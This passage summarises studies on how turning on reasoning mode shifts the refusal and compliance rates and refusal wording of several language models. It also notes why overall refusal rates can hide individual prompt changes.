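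Ri and colleagues compared 32 answers per prompt with reasoning on to 32 with it off. The majority outcome changed for 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B and two other models tended to comply more, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more.

Li and colleagues found much smaller differences in overall rates. In four models, including Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on changed the non-compliance rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The studies used different prompts, and an overall rate can also hide changes in individual outcomes. If 10 of 100 prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 10 others switch the opposite way, the rate stays the same.

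Turning reasoning on can also change how a model words its refusals. In Qwen3-32B, it reduced the share of refusals without an explanation from 18.3 to 8.9 percent and raised the share with an ethical reason from 75.4 to 82.9 percent. A list of refusal words therefore needs separate validation for reasoning mode too.
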